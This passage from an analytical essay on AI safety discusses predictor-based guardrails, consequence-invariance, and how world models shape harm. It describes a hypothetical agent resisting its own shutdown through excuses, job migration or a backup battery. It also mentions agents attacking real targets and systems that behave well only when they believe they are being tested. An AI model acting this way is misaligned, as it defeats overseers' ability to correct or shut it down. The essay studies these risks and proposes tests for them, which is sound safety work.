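The guardrail also casts doubt on the idea that having few outputs keeps a system safe. It might output only one number, but that number would determine which actions another agent could take. If the guardrail had goals, it could approve whichever actions advanced them. Its safety therefore has to come from having no goals, the explanation the MIRI researcher rejected for chess programs.

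A powerful predictor might develop goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) warns that systems trained to imitate people and achieve outcomes can become goal-directed without anyone intending it. Even a pure predictor can affect what it predicts. If it announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the bank fail. A predictor that chose its answers to produce such effects would be acting on the world. The safety case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) therefore includes *consequence-invariance*, which means roughly that the effects of a prediction shouldn't influence which prediction the system learns to make.

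Bengio also argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so one is unlikely to arise by accident. This is reassuring only if training doesn't favour them. Networks that play chess well are also a tiny share of all possible networks, but training finds them because it rewards good chess. The argument therefore depends on removing every reward for influencing the world.

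People could also add the missing goal themselves. Someone could ask the predictor how likely each of 1,000 emails is to keep a server running, and write a short program that sends the one with the highest probability. The predictor and the program together would be a planning agent, even though the predictor hadn't changed. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model can be used to find good actions for any well-defined objective. Bengio doesn't think a technical solution is enough either, and told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons".

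### Harm without true representation

The stock agent that trained with chatbots raises the opposite problem. On a strict teleosemantic theory, it has no states about real people, so it doesn't have an accurate model of them. Yet if the chatbots behaved like real colleagues, an excuse that worked on a chatbot may also work on the manager. If it does, the server stays on and the company loses some control over it.

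Carlsmith's definition covers this case because it applies both to systems that plan with models of power and to systems that come close enough to doing so that the difference doesn't affect our predictions. A system with no genuine representations could therefore count as strategically aware. This seems the right standard for safety, because a system can be competent without having states directed at the world. The accidental network with no training history, for example, would be as dangerous as its trained twin.

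A system can also do harm without a model of people. An inventory program with a misplaced decimal point could order 10,000 pallets of milk instead of 100. The mistake would be expensive, but the program wouldn't resist if someone cancelled the order. Carlsmith gives the similar example of nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to prevent the cleanup. But a planner that models the people who want to correct it could work against them.

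The model also doesn't have to be accurate in every respect. The Claude agents that attacked real targets apparently knew enough about computers to do damage, even though they sometimes treated the targets as simulated. A correct model of their own situation might have stopped them, but whether such knowledge makes an agent safer depends on what the agent is trying to do. A system that behaves well only because it thinks someone is testing it could become more dangerous if it learned that no one was.

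How a system represents the world matters more for how far its harm extends into new situations than for whether it can do harm at all. If the stock agent has learned only to ask for a delay whenever an email contains the word "shutdown", it would do nothing if an electrician's visit appeared in the calendar instead. An agent with a model of what keeps its server running could object to the visit, move its work to another machine or order a backup battery. Developers could test for such a model by describing the same power cut in different ways, sometimes without mentioning the server, and checking whether the agent changes its plans each time. They could also announce the shutdown of a server the agent doesn't use, which should not affect the plans of an agent whose model correctly identifies its own server.
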